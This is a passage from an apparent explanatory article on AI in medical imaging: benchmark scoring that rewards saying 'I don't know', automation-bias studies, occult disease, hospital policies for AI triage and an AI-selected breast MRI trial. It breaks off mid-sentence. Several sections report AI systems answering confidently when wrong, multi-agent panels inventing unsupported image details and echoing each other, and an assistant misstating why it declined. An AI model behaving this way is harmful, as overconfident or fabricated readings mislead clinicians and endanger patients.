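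The lab used 200 cases for RadLE 2.0, released in July 2026, and let models answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each of the 16 models also had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4. A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

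The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. If a wrong answer at full confidence costs 10 points, a model with probability p of being right can expect

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points from answering at full confidence. That is positive only if p is above one half. A model that is right 40% of the time and always answers with full confidence would finish on minus 400, and one that said "I don't know" to everything would beat it with zero. If the middle confidence levels win and lose points in proportion, a model that knew its own chances would do best by never using them. It would claim full confidence whenever it was more likely right than wrong, and otherwise decline. So the total is a fair measure of when to stay silent but a weaker one of whether "fairly sure" means anything.

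The human experts scored 988.7 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Many patterns of answers can produce the same total. A reader could score about 990 by answering every case with full confidence and being right 75% of the time, or by answering 99 cases correctly and declining to answer the other 101.

Other models led on other measures. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to that of the experts, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over to a radiologist. The lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

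Gemini 3 Pro was at least 26 percentage points behind the radiologists on the first version and almost level with them on the second. Since the model was the same, the change must come mainly from the new cases, the new instructions or a different group of experts, so the two versions do not form a single record of progress.

RadLE 2.0 also leaves the footballer's problem largely untested. When a chatbot cannot identify a rare bone tumour that an experienced radiologist would recognise from the same X-ray, "I don't know" reflects the chatbot's limited skill, and the patient needs a better reader. The footballer needs a different scan, because every reader faces the same difficulty with her torn ligament. A chatbot might accurately estimate its chances of identifying rare tumours and still tell her that the ligament looks fine.

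Datta and colleagues deliberately left unanswerable cases out of the first version. They required a single clear diagnosis that a reader could derive from the images provided, and excluded cases that needed a second modality. The Decoder mentions no separate score for unanswerable cases in the second version. The scoring would not suit them anyway, because a model that correctly explains why an X-ray cannot show a ligament would get the same zero as one that gives up. The lab has announced a full paper, which should explain how it chose the 200 cases.

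### Questions that no reader could settle

*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), a study of how medical models behave as the evidence gets worse, notes that researchers rarely evaluate a model's ability to decline to answer as a safety measure. When they do, they often make the missing information obvious. *VisionTrap* (2025) gives the example of asking for the colour of an apple in a picture with no apple. The knee X-ray is a harder test because nothing appears to be missing from the image.

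A test of CXReasonAgent, a chest X-ray assistant, comes closer to checking whether a chatbot knows when an image cannot answer. The assistant combines a language model with specialised tools for measuring X-rays. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) describes how a version built on Gemini 3 Flash was asked 100 questions that these tools could not answer. Fifty were outside the assistant's scope, such as whether a patient should start a certain drug. The other 50 needed information it did not have, such as an earlier X-ray to show whether the heart had grown.

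The assistant gave none of the 100 requested conclusions, but it mostly said that the request was outside its scope, even when the real problem was missing information. One out-of-scope question was whether the X-ray showed pneumonia. X-rays often do show pneumonia, so declining that question reflects a limit on the assistant's task. Someone who hears only "I can't help with that" cannot tell whether to ask another reader, find the old X-ray or have a new scan, so testers should grade the reason given as well as the refusal.

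None of these benchmarks includes a set of diseases that the type of image supplied cannot show. A hospital could build one by the procedure described for detectors, starting with patients who had both a knee X-ray and an MRI. It might choose 50 patients whose MRI showed a torn ligament and 50 whose MRI showed an intact one, then send the chatbot all 100 patients' X-rays with the same question.

Keeping the words identical also helps show whether the X-rays contain any signal. If the model says "torn" for 30 of the 50 torn ligaments and 10 of the 50 intact ones, the question cannot explain the difference, so the X-rays must contain some signal, perhaps flakes of bone, fluid in the joint, or a shortcut such as a different scanner. The expected answer, "an X-ray cannot show this", would then need a small correction. If the two counts are about equal, the model was guessing whenever it answered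 "torn" or "intact".

In the fourth test, the hospital adds the MRI scans. A wrong answer here may not mean that the model cannot read an MRI. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) reports 175 test cases in which a vision-language model gave the right diagnosis from selected evidence but the wrong one when it received everything. Also testing the model on the MRI alone would show whether including the X-ray had caused the error. The ActiveMedAgent system starts with cheap information, such as age and symptoms, and decides at each step whether another modality would improve the diagnosis enough to justify the cost. For the footballer, such a system would have to decide whether to order the MRI at all.

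### When several models confer

Some developers hope to catch errors with multi-agent systems, in which several models each play a specialist, such as a radiologist or a surgeon, and discuss the case until they agree on an answer.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how six medical multi-agent systems reached their answers. They first listed ten common failures found in discussions between agents, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 for text questions and Gemini 3 Flash for image questions. An automated auditor then checked 14,400 cases, using four language models for each kind of question.

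The agents neglected or misinterpreted the type of data they had received in 4.59% of cases, for instance by giving a generic reply without using the image. Some of the 14,400 cases had no image, so if the percentage includes those, the rate for image questions was higher. The auditor detected this failure fairly reliably, with an F1 score of 0.919 against the judgement of medical experts. The F1 score combines the share of real failures the auditor found with the share of the failures it reported that were real.

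Unsupported observations were more common. Agents stated facts or visual details without a basis in the case in 16.63% of all cases, and in 36.14% of those from VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. The auditor's F1 score for this failure was only 0.743, and across all ten types of failure it tended to flag too many cases, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. In one case about a tissue slide, an agent mistook the label on a specimen for a surgical clamp but still chose the right answer, so a test that counted only correct answers would have missed the error.

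Such errors often persisted through later rounds of discussion. In 98.42% of cases, agents repeated their first opinions instead of checking the evidence again. If three agents repeat one agent's description of a scan, their agreement is not independent evidence that the description is correct.

The figure for neglected images could also leave out the behaviour that Asadi and colleagues found. The auditor reads what the agents write, so an agent that invents a detailed description of an X-ray appears to have used it. Rerunning the same panel without the image would expose this, because an agent that had relied on the X-ray should then report that it is missing.

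## What clinicians expect from a system, and how they act on a negative result

When a chatbot or detector misses a disease, the miss usually harms the patient only if someone relies on the result. How much a doctor relies on an unflagged scan depends on what the doctor believes about the program. The doctor may be wrong about what data it received, which conditions it looks for, or how much an unflagged result should lower suspicion.

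### Three mistaken beliefs and one patient

qXR-PTX-PE flagged nothing on the chest X-ray of the woman with the clot in her lung. She is short of breath and her heart is racing, so suppose a careful doctor would put the chance of a clot at about 15%. She needs a D-dimer test and perhaps a CT with dye, but three different doctors could send her home without either.

One doctor thinks the program uses a patient's whole hospital record, because its result appears on the same screen as her pulse and blood tests. He assumes the negative result takes her racing heart into account, but the program received only her X-ray.

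Another doctor knows that the program received only the X-ray, but she thinks the "PE" in the program's name stands for pulmonary embolism, when it stands for pleural effusion. She concludes that the program looked for a clot and found none.

A third doctor gets both of those facts right but is still reassured, because he takes an unflagged X-ray as a sign that the chest is generally healthy. In the imaginary hospital test described earlier, the program flagged 18% of patients with clots and 10% of controls. At those rates, an unflagged X-ray should lower his estimate of the chance of a clot from 15% to about 14%, but he acts as if it had dropped to 1%.

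Doctors can make this last mistake even with a program designed to find clots. Suppose the woman has the CT with dye, her doctor puts the chance of a clot at 40%, and the software detects 90% of clots and has a false alarm rate of 5%. If it flags nothing, the chance that she has a clot is still almost 7%.

There is little evidence on how common each belief is. The FDA's letter about stroke software suggests that some hospitals misunderstood what the software covered and what a missing alert meant. *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* reports that residents often assumed all AI to be "like ChatGPT". A resident who thinks of a chest X-ray program that way might well expect it to read the patient's notes and consider any disease.

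### Telling people what a model cannot see

Hospitals could try to correct doctors' belief about the data by telling them what the program did not receive. Researchers who study human-AI teams use the term "information asymmetry" when a person and a model have different information available. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), who define it this way in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish it from a difference in how well each can use the same information. In their medical example, a radiologist can talk to the patient and read the records, while the model has only the pixels of the X-ray.

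In an experiment outside medicine, people estimated house prices with help from a model. The model had a table of facts about each house, and the people also saw a photograph that the model lacked. Together, the people and the model did better than either did alone. People can therefore use information that a model lacks, at least when it is in front of them.

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2023), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues also used house prices to test whether an explicit reminder helps. They recruited 664 people online, most of whom had little experience browsing for homes. Each participant saw eight facts about a house and a model's price prediction, then estimated the price. The researchers had withheld three of these facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating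 of the materials and finish. This lowered the model's accuracy from 81% to 70%.

Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, and then estimated 12 more without feedback. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

| Reminder of the three missing facts | How much closer to the true price than the model, on average |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, before the practice houses | $15,560 |
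| Before practice and again with every house | $20,226 |

Neither kind of reminder significantly improved accuracy compared with no reminder. Participants with more experience of house prices had tended to rely on their own judgment, but when reminded at every house, they relied more on a combination of the model's prediction and the missing facts.

A single reminder made the less experienced participants less accurate. Holstein and colleagues suggest that knowing something was missing led these participants to adjust their estimates in unhelpful ways, and that naming the missing facts each time prevented this. If junior doctors behave similarly, a general warning during training that "the AI doesn't see everything" could do more harm than good.

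The reminders may have made little difference because most people didn't need them. Across all groups, 80% of participants mentioned using at least one of the missing facts. They had only eight facts to look at, and they learned from the practice prices which ones mattered. An emergency doctor has far more to consider and may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home.

The experiment was also easier than the woman's case because participants could see the missing facts on the screen. The doctor can see the woman's pulse, but her D-dimer result does not exist until somebody orders the test. A reminder would have to prompt the doctor to obtain new information, and neither house-price experiment tested that.

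### Why a second reading of the same image adds little

A doctor who has looked at an X-ray and seen nothing may treat an unflagged result as a second opinion. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a way to calculate what such an opinion is worth:

value the program adds = best achievable result with both sources − best achievable result with the doctor's information alone

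If the program finds the same signs in an X-ray as the doctor does, it adds almost no value, however accurate it is on its own. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure of added value in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. In their experiment with online participants, models improved decisions more when they held more information that the people lacked.

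Suppose 100 patients have a disease that is visible on X-ray in 80 of them and occult in the other 20. A radiologist and a program each detect 90% of the visible cases and none of the occult ones, and each misses visible cases at random, independently of the other.

| Who reads the X-rays | Visible cases missed by all | Hidden cases missed by all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 8 | 20 | 28 |
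| Radiologist and program | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |
| Radiologist and two such programs | 0.08 | 20 | 20.08 |

Each reader misses 28% of cases, and about 21 patients are missed by both. If the readers' misses were unrelated, both would miss only 28% of 28%, or about 8 patients. When both readers call an X-ray clear, they have nearly excluded the visible form of the disease but learned nothing about the hidden form, and a third reader would hardly change that.

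Cases that do not show on a scan can make up a large part of what readers miss. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, cite an earlier study in which radiologists missed 15% of lung cancers on screening CT. Of those, 35% were not visible on the scan, 50% were visible but undetected, and 15% were detected but not recognised as cancer. Another reader could have helped with the last two groups.

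### How radiologists combine their own reading with a program's

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treat their own reading and a program's estimate as if they were independent. The experiment included 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past cases, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data. In one part, 159 radiologists each estimated the probability of disease in 60 cases: 15 with only the X-ray, 15 with the program's estimate added, 15 with the patient's clinical history added, and 15 with both.

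The clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the program's estimate did not, even though the program alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, according to co-author Alex Moehring in Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*.

The average combined gains and losses. Moehring says that radiologists were more accurate with the program than without it when its predictions were confident, particularly when it confidently predicted that the disease was absent. They were less accurate with it when its predictions were uncertain. A confident negative result from a good program can therefore be useful, as long as the X-ray can show the disease and the program checks for it.

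Counting the same negative finding twice makes a disease seem less likely than it is. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees no cloudy area on the X-ray, which halves the odds to 1 to 8, a chance of 11%. The program then gives a low score for the same reason. If she treats the score as new evidence and halves the odds again, she gets 1 to 16, or about 6%. But if the score reflects only what she had already seen, the chance is still 11%.

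In practice, a program will usually pick up something different, so the right answer is somewhere in between. The patient's history helps because it adds information that isn't in the image. A doctor treating the woman with the clot would learn more from hearing that she recently had surgery than from any number of further readings of her X-ray.

Amin and colleagues worked out mathematically how double-counting shared evidence affects a doctor working with a program. When the two share little information, even a modestly accurate program improves the doctor's decisions. With moderate overlap, a weak program makes those decisions worse, and only a sufficiently accurate one improves them. With high overlap, it is best to let either the doctor or the program decide alone. These results assume that the doctor always double-counts shared evidence, and the theory does not show how much overlap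 there is in a particular hospital. If the doctor and the program both have only an image that does not show the disease, choosing between them does not help the patient.

### Shared misses in a breast screening study

Real readers' misses are related to one another even when the disease is visible. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues asked four radiologists to act as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either one of five other radiologists or Breast-SlimView, a commercial program from the French company Hera-MI, which employs one of the researchers. The second reader saw the first reader's marks and could accept or dismiss them, or add new ones.

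The researchers counted each breast separately, which gave 1,760 double readings. In 368 of these, the breast contained a cancer.

| | Second reader found the cancer | Second reader missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reader marked it | 303 | 13 |
| First reader missed it | 20 | 32 |

Second readers missed 45 cancers, including 32 that the first reader had also missed. They missed 62% of the cancers the first reader had missed, compared with 4% of those the first reader had marked. If the two readers' misses had been unrelated, they would have missed only about 6 of the same cancers.

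Some cancers are hard for anyone to see, but the absence of a mark may also have reassured the second readers. The study cannot separate these two causes because the second readers always saw the first reader's marks. The 32 readings may also involve fewer than 32 tumours, because four radiologists read every woman's mammograms and could all miss the same cancer.

All the cancers in the study had originally been found through screening, so it provides little evidence about occult cancers, which mammograms do not show. It does show that two readers can miss the same cancers, even ones that someone had detected. For occult cancers, one would expect the two readers to share nearly all their misses.

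Researchers, like doctors, can mistake agreement for proof. *Navigating the Spectrum* (Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a commercial program with radiologists' reports on the chest X-rays of 1,506 patients at a German hospital. Two specialists reviewed the same X-rays, but only where the program and the report disagreed, so a broken rib that both had missed would count as agreement.

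The largest set of figures from daily practice, on software that detects lung clots on CT, calls for the same caution. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as they read more than 100,000 scans. When the software found no clot, the radiologists agreed 97% of the time, so they reported a clot in about 30 of every 1,000 unflagged scans. This is a reason to keep reading unflagged scans, but it is not the software's miss rate, because some of those 30 reports may have been wrong and both the radiologist and the software may have missed some clots.

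### What readers do when a program is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough. In most recent experiments on it, readers see a wrong answer rather than an empty result. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

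| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions behind these figures were simulated, and the researchers chose the 30% error rate. Readers using a good program in a hospital would see fewer bad suggestions, but they might also trust the program more.

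AI assistance has also led some pathologists to miss cancers, according to *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, which describes young pathologists as the most vulnerable. For chest X-rays, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites evidence that clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable, which weakens the case for relying on a warning alone. This review, written for people who perform ultrasound scans, also notes that nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on real-time ultrasound.

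False alarms seem to affect inexperienced readers most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain artery scans for aneurysms (bulges in the artery wall). When the AI program wrongly marked a normal artery, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the program. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Experience may protect less well when the program fails to mark an aneurysm, because the reader then has no particular spot to check.

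### Mammograms without marks

The most direct test of how clinicians respond when a program fails to mark a cancer is *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). The study used ImageChecker, an early program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The researchers assembled 60 cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included many cancers that the program had missed. Twenty British screening readers saw the mammograms with the program's marks and decided which women to recall for further tests. Their results were so poor that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the marks.

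| How the program had handled the cancer | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest, at 25 percentage points, for cancers in mammograms without any marks. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of this gap may come from differences between the readers. The group with marks also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, by 9 points, although that difference could be due to chance. If it reflects a greater general reluctance to recall patients, the missing marks would account for only about 16 of the 25 points.

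Six senior readers later re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was. From their comments, Alberdi and colleagues classed six of the 30 cancers as probably occult. When those six cancers were excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the program and 54% without it. The missing marks therefore seem to have led readers to overlook cancers they could have seen.

Four of the six probably occult cancers were in unmarked mammograms. Comparing the percentages before and after the researchers excluded these cancers from the analysis gives a rough estimate of how often readers recalled the four. Readers with the program recalled them only about 6% of the time, the same rate as for unmarked mammograms of healthy women. Readers without it recalled them about 36% of the time, compared with 12% for those healthy women.

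Mammography didn't show these cancers, but readers without the program may still have recalled the women because they distrusted the image or saw a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. The senior readers considered all six cases dense, and most of them judged five of the six to be of poor technical quality. A recall for a poor image can still lead to an ultrasound that finds the tumour. Four cancers are only weak evidence, but they suggest that a negative result can remove a useful doubt about whether the image is good enough.

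The researchers offer two explanations for why readers missed visible cancers. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks. Or they may have noticed something doubtful and taken the lack of a mark as a reason to dismiss it, although the program's makers had not designed it to judge what readers found.

The readers also had some reason to rely on a missing mark. All 20 had used ImageChecker before, in a trial where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two unmarked cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody told the readers that the program would do worse. Only ten returned the questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before. The readers misjudged how much a missing mark should lower suspicion, and what they had learned from the earlier cases no longer applied.

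The earlier trial, with 50 readers and 180 cases, found no significant effect of the marks on average sensitivity or specificity. Those averages could have hidden harm to patients whose cancer the program missed, so a hospital that compares its doctors' performance with and without a program should report results for those cases separately.

ImageChecker placed about two marks on every case, and its readers used film. Modern programs raise fewer false alarms, so readers may find their marks more worth following. But a better program also makes the absence of a mark more reassuring, even though that absence is no better evidence against a cancer that the mammogram does not show.

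### When doctors discount a correct result

Doctors also make the opposite mistake of trusting a system too little. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. Of these, 33 said they trusted it when it agreed with them, and 2 said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If radiologists trust the software only when it agrees with them, it cannot correct many of their errors, though the survey measured opinions rather than what they did with actual scans.

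In a study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that a program had correctly marked, roughly one in twelve of those it found. They dismissed none that a human first reader had marked. Some of this distrust was justified, because the program alone cleared only 71.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. Telling the second readers whether the first reader was a program or a person raised the share of first-reader errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. They made 7 of the 13 dismissals when they knew the marks came from a program and 6 when they did not, so knowing the source is unlikely to be the main cause.

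Distrust can also fade with use. In the lung clot study, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was right, or become less willing to challenge it. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to show which explanation is correct. Goldsmith-Pinkham also found that some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all.

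The studies that found too much trust and those that found too little measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues compared how far radiologists moved towards the program's estimate with how far they should have moved, given its accuracy over all cases, and found that they moved too little. Dratsch and colleagues looked at cases where the suggestion was wrong, so any move towards it did harm. The same radiologist could therefore underuse a program overall and still miss a diagnosis by following it.

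The reason for the distrust may differ between professions. In another experiment Moehring described to Krass, fact-checkers sometimes overruled a program that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, mainly because they were overconfident in their own knowledge. The radiologists judged the value of their own reading fairly well but gave too little weight to the program's.

If a program picks up a real trace of occult disease that readers cannot see, as PANDA did on plain CT, a radiologist who checks the marked spot will find nothing and may dismiss a real cancer. If the program flags nothing, a sceptical radiologist may reread the scan. The radiologists in *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* seemed to double-check negative as well as positive suggestions, which took extra time. Rereading can catch a model error or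 a task limit, but it would not reveal the clot on the woman's X-ray, so her doctor also needs to question whether an X-ray can rule one out.

### What clinicians ask to know

Clinicians ask for some of the information that would correct these beliefs. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, staff wanted to understand how the tools work, their limits and their possible unintended consequences. One said that to use a tool as its makers intended, "You have to know what you are dealing with". According to Ewals and colleagues, Cai and colleagues argued in 2019 that a proper introduction to an AI system can be crucial when clinicians decide how to work with it.

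Ewals and colleagues, some of whom work for the medical technology company Philips, tested two such introductions on 20 radiologists from seven Dutch hospitals. The program looked for lung nodules on CT scans. One tutorial explained its abilities and common mistakes using three example scans, which included nodules it had missed. The other added four questions, with feedback on the answers. Each radiologist then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the program's results.

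Both tutorials improved the radiologists' understanding of the program. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their assessments after seeing its results. This suggests that the added questions made no large difference, although a study with ten radiologists in each group could easily have missed a small one. Since every radiologist received a tutorial, the study cannot show whether having one affects decisions.

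In 82 of 140 assessments, the program's results changed radiologists' confidence in the nodules they had reported, usually by raising it. The radiologists changed the number of nodules in only 27 assessments. The program had marked at least one real nodule on every scan, so they never had to decide what to do when it found nothing.

To study that decision, researchers could give emergency doctors the history and X-ray of the woman with the clot, along with the program's unflagged result, and ask what they would do next. Doctors would be randomly assigned to groups. The first would learn only the program's name. The second would also learn that the program received only the X-ray, the third that it does not look for clots, and the fourth how little an unflagged X-ray should change the chance of a clot. A control group would see the case without any program. The main result would be the share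 of doctors in each group who order a D-dimer test or a CT, because a doctor can answer every question about the program correctly and still send her home without either test.

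## Turning test results into conditions for use

Suppose that in testing, the imaginary hospital's chest X-ray program flagged 57 of 60 large pneumothoraces, 24 of 40 small ones, 18 of 100 patients with a clot in the lung and 10% of the controls. The hospital can refuse the program or use it for fewer purposes than the maker allows. It can also forbid staff to rule out disease because the program did not flag an X-ray, or require another examination for certain patients whatever the program reports.

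The AI met the hospital's condition for large pneumothoraces but not for small ones. The hospital can therefore use its own policy to limit the AI to large pneumothoraces, although only the maker can change the official intended use. This limit does not help patients with small pneumothoraces, so the policy also has to specify who reads the unflagged X-rays and how soon.

Refusing the program makes sense when a hospital wants it mainly to detect a disease the input data cannot show, or when no one would catch the cases it misses. A clinic with no radiologist, no D-dimer test and no CT scanner should not buy this program to look for clots. The same program might suit a large emergency department that already tests for clots in other ways.

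### Ordering a queue and sending patients home

The next table applies the test results to the department's 10,000 patients a year. For diseases without a result above, the table uses assumed rates: the program flags 80% of pneumonias, 54% of small cancers and 3 of the 8 aortic tears, and it flags patients with heart attacks as often as controls.

| Condition | Cases a year | Flagged | Not flagged |
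|---|---|---|---|
| Large pneumothorax | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Small pneumothorax | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Pneumonia | 900 | 720 | 180 |
| Lung cancer under 2 cm | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Clot in a lung artery | 150 | 27 | 123 |
| Tear in the aorta | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Heart attack | 350 | 35 | 315 |
| None of these | 8,482 | 848 | 7,634 |

In the first case, the hospital uses the program only to order the radiologist's queue. Twenty X-rays are waiting, and each takes three minutes to read. If the radiologist reads them in order of arrival, patients wait 28.5 minutes on average. If the program flags three X-rays and the radiologist reads those first, the flagged patients wait 3 minutes on average and the other 17 wait 33 minutes. A woman with an unflagged clot therefore waits four or five minutes longer on average, but she loses no time if her doctor orders the D-dimer test without waiting for the X-ray.

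An unflagged X-ray can wait longer on a busy night, because newly flagged X-rays keep moving ahead of it. The hospital should set a maximum wait for unflagged X-rays. A radiologist then still reads every X-ray, as with the mammograms in the MASAI trial.

If the hospital sends the 8,282 unflagged patients home, 648 of them, or about 1 in 13, will have one of the listed diseases. Most of the danger comes from diseases that the program does not look for. Before the X-ray, 5.1% of patients have a clot, an aortic tear or a heart attack, compared with 5.3% of the unflagged patients. The share rises slightly because the program flags many people with pneumonia and few with these three diseases.

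A hospital can work out how sensitive a program would have to be before doctors could rely on its silence. Let p be the chance of the disease before the test and r the highest residual risk the doctors would accept:

sensitivity needed = 1 − specificity × [r ÷ (1 − r)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p]

The woman has a 15% chance of a clot, and doctors would stop looking for one if that chance fell to 2%. For a negative result to lower it that far, a program with a specificity of 90% needs a sensitivity of about 90%. This program has a sensitivity of 18%, and a small adjustment to its threshold would not close the gap.

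The same formula shows why the hospital must set this condition for the patients in whom a doctor would seriously consider a clot, rather than for all patients together. Only 1.5% of the 10,000 have a clot, so the risk is below 2% before anyone takes an X-ray. A program that never flagged a clot would therefore pass, and its supplier could truthfully say that 98.5% of unflagged patients have no clot.

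### Choosing who gets a second examination

For the chest pain patients, the hospital can select by symptoms and assess anyone with unexplained breathlessness for a clot, whether or not the AI flags them. Breast screening can't select this way because the women screened have no symptoms. MRI finds many cancers that mammograms do not show, but few countries could offer it to every woman, so most would have to choose who gets it.

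The Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial used an AI tool, AISmartDensity, to select women for supplemental MRI. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool combines three scores for each mammogram. The scores estimate the woman's risk of developing breast cancer within five years, how easily her tissue could hide a tumour, and whether the image shows signs of existing cancer. The second score comes closest to measuring the limits of mammography for an individual woman.

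The researchers scored 59,354 women at Karolinska University Hospital whose mammograms radiologists had read as negative. The 4,103 women (6.9%) with the highest scores were eligible for the trial. Of the 3,821 women invited, 1,315 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 of them to an MRI scan, which 559 had, and 652 to ordinary screening only. The recruitment figures come from Strand (2026), *Forskningsrapport*, a report to the Swedish breast cancer charity that helped fund the work.

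MRI found cancer in 36 of the 559 examinations, or 64.4 per 1,000. Radiologists recalled 95 women, of whom 36 had cancer, 35 had a biopsy that showed no cancer, and 24 still had no final answer when the paper appeared.

Salim and colleagues compare their 64.4 cancers per 1,000 MRI scans with the 16.5 in DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. Strand describes this as about 15 scans to find one cancer with the new method, compared with about 60 with the old one. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the two trials also differed in other ways. DENSE invited women aged 50 to 75, while the Swedish programme screens women aged 40 to 74. The women who accept an invitation may also differ, and 19% of those in the Swedish trial had a relative with breast cancer. Different radiologists had read the mammograms beforehand, so different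 cancers remained for MRI to find.

A fair comparison of choosing women by score and by breast density would give MRI to women picked by either method in the same screening programme. In the Swedish data, the two groups overlapped little. Only 682 of the 4,103 high-scoring women were in the densest category, and another 4,833 women in that category did not score high enough. The trial did not give those 4,833 women MRI, so we don't know how many cancers it would have found.

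In hindsight, some of the 36 women's mammograms showed subtle signs of cancer, so not all the high scores indicated occult cancers. Salim and colleagues plan to have radiologists reread the mammograms, and they suggest that rereading those of high-scoring women might avoid some MRI scans. But for 16 of the 36 cancers, the risk or masking score was higher than the score for signs of cancer, so a tool designed only to detect tumours might have missed some of them.

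The trial's main result came out at the end of November 2026. Over 27 months, the researchers counted what they call early detection failures: interval cancers, invasive cancers over 15 mm, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 4.8 failures per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without, or about 3 women and 17 women. With so few cases, a rough calculation puts the true reduction anywhere from 40% to 95%. At the observed rates, a programme would prevent one failure for every 47 women it offered MRI.

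The count of three seems too low to include large tumours found by the extra MRI. In the 2024 paper, a quarter of the tumours measured 17 mm or more, and three cancers had reached the lymph nodes. The researchers probably treated these cancers as successes, which favours the MRI group. But the effect on the result is small, because interval cancers account for 19.4 of the 21.3 per 1,000 difference.

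This comparison is randomised, so it is good evidence that MRI helps the women the tool selects, but it does not compare the tool with breast density. Hall reports that Strand's team compared the drop of 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 with a drop of 4.1 in DENSE, but this is again a comparison between two trials.

The trial also gives a rare figure, the rate of delayed detection among women whom an AI tool did not select. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) puts it at just under 3 per 1,000, using slightly different totals of 59,810 women, of whom 4,555 (7.6%) had a high score. If the rates held for everyone, ordinary screening would lead to about 120 late detections in the high-scoring group and about 160 among the rest. The low-scoring women have a much lower risk, but they account for more than half of the cases because there are so many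 of them.

MRI for every high-scoring woman would then prevent about 97 of roughly 280 late detections, or 35%. It would prevent fewer if many women declined, as about two-thirds of those invited to the trial did. A letter to a low-scoring woman should therefore not suggest that the AI has ruled out a hidden cancer.

Gudmundsson adds that longer follow-up is needed to show whether earlier detection reduces breast cancer deaths, and that researchers have yet to study the cost. AISmartDensity is still a research tool without approval for clinical use, and its developers trained it only on images from one manufacturer's equipment.

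### Two ways to word a negative result

Back in the emergency department, the doctor sees only a line of text next to the X-ray. The hospital could choose this one:

> Chest X-ray normal. No abnormality found.

Or it could choose this:

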